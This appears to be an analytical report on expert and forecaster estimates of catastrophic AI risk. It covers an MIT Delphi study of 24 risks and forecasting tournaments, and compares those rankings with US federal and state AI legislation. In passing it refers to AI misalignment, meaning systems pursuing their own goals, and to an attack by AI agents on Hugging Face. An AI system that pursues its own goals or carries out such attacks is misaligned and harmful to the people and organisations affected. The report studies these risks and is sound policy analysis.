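Saeri and colleagues looked for people with at least two years' experience in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. They sent 826 invitations to experts in their own database and to colleagues those experts nominated, and 163 people (20%) completed the survey. About 109 other participants apparently came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants came from 37 countries. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at companies that build the most capable models.

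The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all three. In the later rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings, the other experts' comments, and language-model summaries of those comments.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. These points determine the risk's average severity. An expert who gives 50 points each to levels 3 and 4 produces an average of 3.5. An expert who gives 10, 20, 20, 10 and 40 points to levels 1 to 5 produces the same average but sees a 40% chance of catastrophe, while the first expert sees none. The study therefore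 reports both the probability of catastrophe and the average severity, which can rank risks differently.

Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers left this second description vague because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor people's answers, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

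### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm. The table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
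| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

An expert using this scale could give a risk the top rating, "catastrophic", for its effects on money, privacy or democracy alone, though most people would probably take the word to mean mass death. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which describes a dashboard of risk forecasts, treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage. At that rate, a million deaths would equal $2.2 trillion, 22 times the financial threshold in the Delphi study.

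Experts rated the harm over five years, so steady losses could also add up to a catastrophe without a single disaster. One expert doubted that modest measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, a rate that would total $100 billion by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported by the FBI for 2025. Five years at that rate would pass $100 billion, although only the losses that AI causes should count.

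Even that last condition was unclear to some participants. One asked whether to count all the harm from a biased system or only the harm beyond what people would have caused without AI. The two amounts could be very different, since a biased hiring program may replace an equally biased manager.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas. On their scale, an authoritarian takeover of a country and a loss of $100 million both count as "severe". They tested the scale on six experts beforehand and raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. The change left a gap, so a $50 billion loss fits no level. They argue that a single scale for 24 very different risks is bound to be imprecise, and that a separate Delphi study could settle on a better one.

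### The most severe risks

The next table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. It also includes "AI pursuing its own goals" (misalignment) because that category is closest to loss of control.

| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe by 2030, with mitigations | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
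| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 71 |
| Misalignment | Not in the top five | About 17% | 9% | 125 |

The top five risks are so close that their order means little. Only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the first from the fifth, and the intervals around their probabilities of catastrophe all overlap. The ranking also depends on the measure. Misalignment is outside the top five by average severity, but its probability of catastrophe is higher than that of false information. False information made the top five because experts expected it to cause substantial or severe harm. The average also understates how much worse a catastrophe is, because it treats the step from severe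 to catastrophic as no larger than the step from negligible to minor.

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more. They didn't ask about the combined risk, and the outcomes are probably linked. For example, a single cyberattack by an AI agent could count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and misalignment at once.

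The percentages are also easy to misread. Experts gave an average probability of about 21% to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, which International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported in its headline as "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The average would be the same if every expert had given 21%, so it doesn't show how many experts believe in that risk.

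With pragmatic mitigations, experts still put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks, and above 10% for five. They gave 12% to environmental harm, to dangerous capabilities, and to weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% to power centralization and to inequality and unemployment. The estimates fell most for the risks that started highest, perhaps because experts thought these were easier to reduce, because measures were already under way, or because high estimates have more room to fall.

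A high starting point doesn't explain everything, though. Power centralization and competitive dynamics started at similar levels, but the first fell by about two-fifths and the second by more than half. The wording of the scenario may be partly responsible, because it assumes that companies and governments all make sensible efforts to reduce risk, which in effect means they have already stopped racing one another. That assumption does less to reduce concentrated power, which one participant called "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies building AI are best placed to profit from it.

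Experts agreed more about who should act than about how likely a catastrophe is. They rated governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, and developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for nearly every risk. They rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus on these questions only when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median.

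They set no such test for severity, and the experts differed sharply on how many points to give catastrophe. On misalignment, one participant wrote that "we have no unified theory" of how AI systems come to have their own goals, while another doubted that today's AI tools could have goals of their own.

### What worries experts most

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks, from the full list of 24, that concerned them most for the next five years. The most common choices were:

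- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%);
- power centralization (23.5%);
- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (22.1%);
- loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a view of the facts (21.6%);
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them on average. Even the most popular choice got only about twice that, so the experts' concerns were widely spread. Competitive dynamics and false information are among the five most severe risks but not among the five most common concerns. The largest contrast that Saeri and colleagues point out is for overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked 8th among the experts' concerns and 20th by severity.

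One reason for the difference is that only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, whereas everyone chose their top concerns. A cyberattack specialist may have chosen overreliance after reading news stories about teenagers and chatbots, without having studied the risk. The severity scale may also miss what people dislike about a risk. It has no category for loneliness or weakened judgment, so a harm that slightly affects millions of people can score low and still worry experts.

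The severity ranking better identifies the risks that could do the most damage, while the concern ranking better shows which risks experts want people to pay attention to. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and dangerous capabilities are in the top five on both lists, so their high position is the study's most reliable result.

### The tournament of 2022

Forecasters provide a check on the experts' probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on the risks in question. They predicted the chance of human extinction and of a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

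*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the results, gives the median forecasts for 2100. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 9%. For extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

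The two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight, but both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, and superforecasters put it at 0.074%. Both groups also ranked AI first when the organizers asked which area should get extra resources.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with incentives to share the best reasons, left both sides' views almost unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute then paired worried experts with sceptical forecasters, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. The researchers looked for near-term events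 that would settle the dispute, but expected one of the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one point. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of very bad effects from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%, so much of their disagreement was about when the harm would come.

Participants and readers have suggested other explanations. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), and those who stayed may have been the most interested in the subject. Superforecasters have built their records on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two, and may rely too heavily on the past when they consider something new.

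Later events have not shown which group to trust. By the time the institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On those questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly.

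### Forecasts since 2025

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. This can show who changes their mind and separate real changes from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, respondents answered a direct question about harm from AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters were therefore slightly more pessimistic than experts, whereas experts were the more pessimistic group in the 2022 tournament, which used a far higher threshold for harm.

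Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by each group's probability for 2050 gives about a 16% chance by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters, though multiplying medians gives only an approximation. The table compares these forecasts with the highest probability from the Delphi study.

| Source | Harm | Period | Probability |
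|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | From dangerous capabilities: over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | To 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | An AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2031 | About 16% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | To 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-caused death of over 10% of humanity | To 2030 | 0.3% |
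| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | To 2050 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | To 2100 | 5% |

The threshold explains most of the difference between 21.5% and 0.3%, because 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people. It doesn't explain why the Delphi figure for one risk is higher than the panel's figure for any kind of AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people. That is probably partly because the panel's question leaves out harms that build up slowly and harms such as the loss of democracy.

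The averages also differ, since the Delphi study reports means and the panel reports medians. If nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. When experts disagree as much as the Delphi group did about catastrophe, a few very worried people can raise the mean a good deal.

The ninth wave also produced a rough ranking of causes. Forecasters most often expected an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They thought transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon were less likely causes. But the low threshold favours accidents, and weapons might rank higher if the question were about a million deaths.

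All of these forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. The institute asked experts to consider a slow scenario, in which AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2050 was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. Anyone who underestimates AI progress is therefore likely to give lower risk figures than they would if they had judged its speed correctly.

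Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest behind, while AI experts did better but were still too slow. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than AI company leaders, who warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was imminent. Todd found that those leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about the pace. The slow scenario is therefore a poor guide, though faster progress doesn't prove that the danger is greater, since safeguards may improve as well.

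Experts and superforecasters may be converging on AI's importance. In the panel's first wave, superforecasters most often expected AI to matter about as much as a "technology of the decade", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. By the eighth wave, both groups most often chose "technology of the century".

The institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models on its dashboard was a 0.47% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity. These figures are higher than the experts'. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model has matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions, but nobody can check yet whether that skill extends to events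 that have never happened.

### A ranking from outside the field

People who don't specialize in AI risk rank it against wars, recessions and epidemics. For *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts worldwide on global risks in 2026, up to 2028 and up to 2036. In the ranking up to 2028, misinformation and disinformation come second and societal polarization third. The Forum notes that technology such as AI helps spread false content. It treats other dangers from AI, under the heading "AI at large", as medium- to long-term concerns.

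The survey's respondents agree with the Delphi experts that false or manipulative information is a serious near-term danger. The survey gives little information about the rest of the 24 risks. A respondent who fears AI-guided weapons may well have chosen armed conflict, and one who fears an AI-designed virus may have chosen infectious diseases, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the concern about each is about AI. The period also matters, because experts who look two years ahead think of what is already happening, while those who look ten years ahead have more room to worry about AI systems that don't exist yet.

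### How far to trust the rankings

People who agree to spend hours rating AI risks are probably more worried about them than people who don't take part. In the Delphi study, four out of five people the researchers invited directly did not take part, and some participants volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

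Concern about AI extends beyond people who study its risks for a living. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models. But that survey may also attract worried people, and a person's view on the pace of development doesn't show which risks they rank highest.

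The panel's geographic mix is a plainer weakness. Of the 211 Delphi participants who gave a region, 167 (79%) worked in North America or Europe, 17 in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean and two in Africa. Two people can't show whether African experts would rank surveillance or job losses above AI races. The researchers tried to recruit a diverse group and suggest that later studies could give more weight to under-represented people, but weighting would help little for regions where almost nobody took part.

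Some results are also fragile because few experts rated the risk. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, but only 34 experts said they knew about it. If one of them had lowered an estimate from 70% to zero, the average would have dropped from 12% to 10%. The 95% intervals show how much the averages might vary with a different sample of similar people, but they don't correct for who volunteered.

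The ratings are also harder to compare across risks because a different group rated each one. If specialists in environmental harm are more pessimistic by temperament than specialists in discrimination, the ranking will partly reflect that difference. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone chose from the full list, but the answers include those of people who know little about most of the risks. Saeri and colleagues preferred specialists for the severity ratings because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They concede that forecasters might give better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they call 10% likely would happen closer to 10% of the time.

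Nobody can test calibration on events this rare, and small changes in wording can change the estimates enormously. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but the tournament didn't test this.

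Even a carefully designed panel can include questions that mislead readers. One question in the first waves of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel asked people to predict how other panellists would judge the state of AI. After critics objected to it, the institute revised its report and public summary, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

Saeri and colleagues defend their probabilities as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That standard is loose enough to count an estimate of 20% as consistent with a true probability of 2%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's page on the results, adds that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks. In support, the paper cites guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. Engineers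 can estimate a dam's failure rate from physical measurements and past failures, whereas the Delphi figures are averages of opinion. The paper says in its footnotes that 10% is a convenient reference level and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

The study's experts gave their last answers in November 2025, before the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face and before superforecasters and experts saw how fast models improved in 2026. In a new round, experts might rate misalignment as a greater risk, or they might rate every risk higher without changing the order.

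The Delphi researchers didn't ask which risks can be reduced, or at what cost. The mitigation scenario comes closest, but it doesn't specify any measures, so a large fall in estimated risk may mean that experts have a particular remedy in mind or only that they hope one exists. Saeri and colleagues say that their ranking therefore reflects perceived danger, and that a government might sensibly spend money first on a moderate risk that is easy to fix. For a grave risk that nobody knows how to reduce, they suggest a different response may be needed, such as restricting a system's use or pausing its development.

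## Comparing the laws with the rankings

Researchers at MIT used the same list of 24 risks to sort legal documents and to survey experts, so the two sets of results fit in one table. The document counts come from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, which covers 684 US federal documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The severity ranking comes from the 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025.

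The federal study itself compares industries, so the table below puts its counts for each risk beside the experts' ranking. The table ranks the risks by detail, meaning the number of documents that contain specific measures, and by depth, meaning the share of documents mentioning a risk that contain such measures.

| Risk | Place by severity | Documents mentioning it | Documents with detail | Place by mentions | Place by detail | Place by depth |
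|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 1 | 123 (18%) | 40 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 2 | 251 (37%) | 41 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3 | 112 (16%) | 48 | 10 | 7 (tied) | 3 |
| Power centralization | 4 | 21 (3%) | 1 | 21 | 21 (tied) | 22 |
| False information | 5 | 91 (13%) | 25 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 20 | 82 (12%) | 24 | 14 | 14 | 10 (tied) |
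| Misalignment | Below 5 | 38 (6%) | 10 | 17 (tied) | 18 | 14 |
| Security flaws in AI systems | Below 5 | 332 (49%) | 73 | 1 | 2 | 17 |

Experts rated dangerous capabilities the most severe risk, but they rank 9th in mentions. Power centralization ranks 4th in severity but appears in only 21 documents, only one of which sets out measures against it. Nearly half the documents mention security flaws, which experts did not place among the five most severe risks. Overreliance ranks 20th in severity but appears in almost four times as many documents as power centralization.

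In the table, federal documents cover the five most severe risks about as often as all 24 risks on average. Each of the five appears in an average of 120 documents, compared with 110 across all 24. The average number of documents with detailed measures is 31 per risk for the top five and 33 overall. Coverage varies widely within the top five, with one risk covered very often and another almost never.

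### Bills mixed with enacted laws

The 684 documents include bills that never passed, so the table shows what people in the federal government wrote about. The study gives no separate counts for enacted documents, but readers could redo the count for those alone, because AGORA records each document's status and the MIT AI Risk Repository's interactive chart lets users filter by it.

Other counts from AGORA indicate what an enacted-only version would contain. The Emerging Technology Observatory found 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and 37 more from the defence act of December 2025. If all of these are in the corpus, they make up about 27% of it, and four out of five come from defence acts. Executive orders, regulations and a few other statutes would add to the total, but the new ranking would still largely describe what the Pentagon must do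 with AI. Security flaws would probably stay near the top, and fraud would probably fall.

Filtering can only lower a count, so the existing figures are upper limits. At most one enacted federal document in the corpus has detailed measures on power centralization, and at most ten have them on misalignment. Filtering could still raise the percentages, because it would also reduce the total number of documents.

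A table of only enacted laws would also reflect older concerns. The AI training act for procurement officials took 445 days to become law, and a provision on flood forecasting research took 664 days. Laws enacted by January 2026 partly reflect what worried legislators a year or two earlier, while the experts answered in the autumn of 2025.

### Breadth or depth, severity or concern

Much of the order changes when risks are ranked by depth instead of mentions. Depth is the share of documents mentioning a risk that cover it in detail. Security flaws drop from 1st to 17th, with a depth of 22%, while exposure to toxic content, which appears in only 38 documents, rises to 1st with 45%. Depth is unreliable for rare risks because a single document can change it substantially. If one more of the 21 documents on power centralization had contained specific measures, that risk's depth would have doubled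 from 5% to 10%.

The choice of measure matters less for most of the gravest risks. Dangerous capabilities rank 9th or 10th on every measure, and power centralization ranks 21st or 22nd. Competitive dynamics vary the most, from 4th by mentions to 19th by depth.

The documents appear to match experts' top concerns less closely than they match the severity ranking. The five most common concerns each appear in 85 documents on average, compared with 120 for the five most severe risks. Almost all of the difference comes from competitive dynamics, which are on the severity list but not on the list of concerns. Without them, the other four most severe risks average 87. The number of documents with detailed measures is nearly the same for both lists (30 for the concerns, 31 for the severe risks).

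Readers can also sort the risks by chance of catastrophe in the charts of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* also gives the combined chance of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm. A comparison of catastrophic risks should not use that combined measure, because it ranks a risk that will almost certainly cost a few million dollars above one with a 20% chance of killing millions of people and an 80% chance of doing nothing.

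### Races between developers and competition with China

Competitive dynamics have the best coverage of the five most serious risks, but the count may be wrong. The category is the danger that companies or countries racing one another will release unsafe systems. A document that addresses it might set a common safety standard so that no developer gains by skipping tests. A bill to keep the United States ahead of China encourages the race, but it may be counted too because it uses the same words.

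Two facts suggest that the language model counted such bills. Only 16% of the documents it flagged for competitive dynamics contain detailed measures, as one would expect if many of them merely mention competition. Competitive dynamics also seem to be a subject specific to Washington. They are covered in 251 federal documents, compared with 163 for lack of transparency, but in the whole archive of about 1,000 documents transparency is among the five most covered risks and competitive dynamics are not. The state and foreign documents must therefore include at least 88 more on transparency than on competitive dynamics.

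Neither fact proves the error, because a federal bill could seriously discuss the dangers of a race with China. Checking would require reading the 41 documents with detailed coverage and a sample of the other 210. Competitive dynamics would fall to 8th place if half of the 251 were false flags, and to 20th, just ahead of power centralization, if nine in ten were. Governance failure, in 2nd place, has a similar problem with false flags.

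### The swapped labels

The other error is in the study's appendix. The version of September 16, 2026 prints the definition of weapons and cyberattacks under the name "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and the definition of fraud under the name of weapons and cyberattacks. Two readings are possible.

| Risk | If the names are right | If the definitions are right |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 mentions, 48 in detail | 160 mentions, 62 in detail |
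| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 160 mentions, 62 in detail | 112 mentions, 48 in detail |

On the second reading, weapons and cyberattacks rise from 10th place to 7th and fraud drops from 7th to 10th. The discrepancy probably arose because the MIT website and the published taxonomy number these two risks in opposite order, and somebody matched names to definitions by number. If the team made this mistake only when compiling the appendix, the names are right and the counts are sound. A document with an obvious subject can test this. For example, if the names are right, the Take It Down Act should score 3 on fraud, the category that contains sexual deepfakes, and 1 on weapons.

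The expert survey may have the same problem. Saeri and colleagues report that weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, but PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article on a trade news site, puts fraud and scams first with 27%. The article also lists false information where the paper has loss of consensus reality, so its ranking may be a mistake. But the paper's supplement quotes a panellist who worries about risk "4.2" and then describes phishing and cloned voices. The paper numbers fraud 4.3, so panellists probably saw the other numbering, in which fraud is 4.2.

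If the analysts matched answers to risk names by number, the experts' most common concern would be fraud, and deepfakes, the main subject of state laws, would look well chosen. The severity ratings seem safer, because the comments the paper quotes to explain the weapons rating are about cyberattacks. The published data should show whether the analysts matched the answers this way.

### A rank correlation

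A rank correlation condenses the comparison into one number. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 if two lists put the risks in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n risks, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The natural choice for n is 23, leaving out AI welfare, because no federal document mentions it and experts found it hard to place on the severity scale. Saeri and colleagues show the full severity ranking only as a chart, but figures for the chance of catastrophe under business as usual have been published for at least eight risks, seven in their paper and one, for environmental harm, in PPC Land. Tied risks in the table each get the average of their ranks.

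| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | Expert rank | Documents mentioning it | Document rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 1 | 123 | 3 | 4 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 2 | 112 | 4 | 4 |
| Power centralization | 18% | 3 | 21 | 8 | 25 |
| Misalignment | 17% | 5 | 38 | 6.5 | 2.25 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 5 | 38 | 6.5 | 2.25 |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 5 | 251 | 2 | 9 |
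| Governance failure | 14% | 7 | 267 | 1 | 36 |
| False information | 13% | 8 | 91 | 5 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 91.5, so the correlation is 1 − 549/504, or −0.09. For these eight risks, the experts' order therefore does not predict the order in the documents. Excluding governance failure and competitive dynamics, the two risks with the most doubtful counts, raises the correlation to 0.49 for the remaining six. The formula is slightly inaccurate when risks tie, and an exact calculation gives −0.12 and 0.47. Using the other reading of the swapped labels changes either correlation by less than 0.1.

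Neither result is strong enough to rule out chance. With eight risks, a correlation has to be about 0.74 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and with 23 risks about 0.41. The eight risks also come mostly from the top of the experts' list, where the estimates are so close that their order is partly noise. A calculation on all 23 would be much more informative, and anyone can do it with the team's public data. It should include versions with and without the two doubtful risks, because they can change the result from no relation to a moderate one.

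Even a reliable correlation would treat a risk with one strong law as neglected, since it uses only the number of documents.

### Finance, health care and the divergence score

The federal study's own comparison asks whether documents on a risk mention the industries that experts consider most vulnerable to it. For each pair of a risk and an industry, it calculates:

divergence = normalized vulnerability − share of coverage

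Experts rated vulnerability from 1 to 5, and the study subtracts 1 and divides by 4 to put the median rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of coverage is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the industry. For fraud in finance and insurance, experts gave a median rating of 5, which becomes 1.00. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80. A negative figure would mean that the industry gets more attention than its rating suggests. (This example depends on the fraud label being right. If those 160 documents are really about weapons, it is less surprising that so few of them mention finance.)

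The study squares each industry's 24 divergences, averages them and takes the square root to get one score. Squaring gives large divergences more weight. For example, divergences of 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of 0.58, while two divergences of 0.5 give 0.50. Squaring also removes minus signs, so excessive attention raises an industry's score just as neglect does.

A second score takes depth into account. It replaces the share of coverage with the square root of the product of that share and an adjusted depth, which is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the proportion of documents that go into detail. If 40% of the documents on fraud in finance went into detail, the adjusted depth would be 0.46, the square root of 0.20 × 0.46 would be 0.30, and the divergence would be 0.70. That is smaller than the first score of 0.80 even though most of the documents lack detail, so the two scores can't be compared with each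 other and can only be used separately to rank industries.

Finance has the largest gap between expert ratings and the share of documents that mention it. Experts gave it the highest possible rating on 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents in each of the seven risk groups mention it. When the comparison also counts how much detail the documents give, finance and health care have the largest gaps. Federal documents on AI are mostly about the government, and public administration has one of the smallest gaps by share of mentions. Public administration and national security are the only industries covered in detail by more than half of the documents that mention them.

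Finance's rank by breadth doesn't change when the study leaves out AI welfare. Health care's rank is less stable, because lowering the 0.1 in the depth formula to 0.05 makes it swap ranks with national security.

A more serious objection is that AGORA leaves out nearly all the general rules for banks, insurers and hospitals, which are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country. The study acknowledges this but argues that AI may cause problems those rules don't cover, such as decisions nobody can explain. States have also filled part of the gap in health care.

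The score also does little to show how neglected particular risks are. Each risk counts equally in an industry's total, so the 21 documents on power centralization weigh as much as the 332 on security flaws. Adding or removing just one of those 21 can shift a share by nearly five percentage points.

### Weighting the laws

So far every document has counted equally. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* lists this among its limitations, since a narrow provision and a major executive action add the same amount to the totals. The problem is worse for state laws, where dozens of statutes address one crime and a few govern the largest AI developers.

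The next table compares state laws on sexual deepfakes with those on frontier AI. The deepfake figures start from the 63 laws that Ding and colleagues read, and the ranges allow for three laws that came later or were left out.

| What counts | Sexual deepfakes | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| All enacted laws | 63 to 66 | 3 |
| Laws aimed at technology companies or their products | 5 to 8 | 3 |
| Laws aimed at those who make or offer the AI tool itself | 2 to 4 | 3 |

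Laws on deepfakes outnumber laws on the other subject by more than 20 to one, but about the same number of laws on each subject bind the people behind the AI system.

The experts' views on responsibility are a reason to give weight to whom a law applies to. They held developers and governments mainly responsible, and users moderately responsible at most. One panellist compared AI to a knife, whose maker shouldn't be held responsible for a stabbing, but this was a minority view. Most deepfake laws therefore target people whom the majority didn't consider mainly responsible.

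When another state passes a deepfake law, it protects people who had no such protection, but a second frontier law mostly binds the same handful of companies as the first. Three frontier laws may therefore do nearly as much as 30. Even so, no state or country can cover every developer, and MIT points out that the world could still be at risk if one country regulated dangerous capabilities and others didn't.

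If laws are weighted by binding force, those against sexual deepfakes count for more than the frontier AI laws, because sharing a sexual deepfake can lead to prison, while SB 53 relies on disclosure and modest fines. The other two frontier laws were not yet in force in December 2026.

No formula settles how much these features should count, so the conclusion depends on how much weight a reader gives each frontier law. The 63 deepfake laws and three frontier laws balance if one frontier law is worth 21 deepfake laws. At any higher weight, the states have done more about catastrophic risk than about deepfakes. Someone who thinks disclosure achieves little should use a lower weight and conclude that the states have done more about deepfakes. If only California's law counts, the balancing weight rises to 63.

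Weighting widens the gap for federal documents. Forty of them describe detailed measures on dangerous capabilities, but no federal statute requires developers to reduce that risk. The lead of security flaws is also less significant than it seems, because the enacted provisions on them mainly bind the Defense Department.

### The gaps that survive

The gap between expert concern and legal coverage is best supported for power centralization. It is among the five gravest risks by both severity and concern, and among the five least covered in both the federal documents and the whole archive. Experts put its chance of catastrophe above 10% even with sensible mitigations, as they do for only four other risks. Neither labelling problem affects this result. Weighting the laws can't close the gap, because almost no AI law in any major jurisdiction addresses the subject. Even the figure of 21 would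 be too high, given the model's known tendency to flag too much. Only competition law could narrow the gap, and nobody has measured how much of it applies.

Environmental harm and inequality look similar. Both stay above 10% with mitigations. The federal documents mention environmental harm 38 times, two of them in detail, and inequality 36 times, seven of them in detail. But few experts rated environmental harm, and counts of AI laws usually leave out data-center laws. Ordinary employment law also protects some of the workers whom AI affects.

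The size of the gap between the laws and the expert rankings on misalignment depends on the measure. Misalignment is outside the top five risks by severity, although PPC Land reports that 18% of the experts chose it as a top concern. Only ten federal documents discuss it in detail, which the state frontier laws and the European code partly make up for. However the risks are weighted, no American law in force requires a developer to reduce the risk of misalignment to a set standard.

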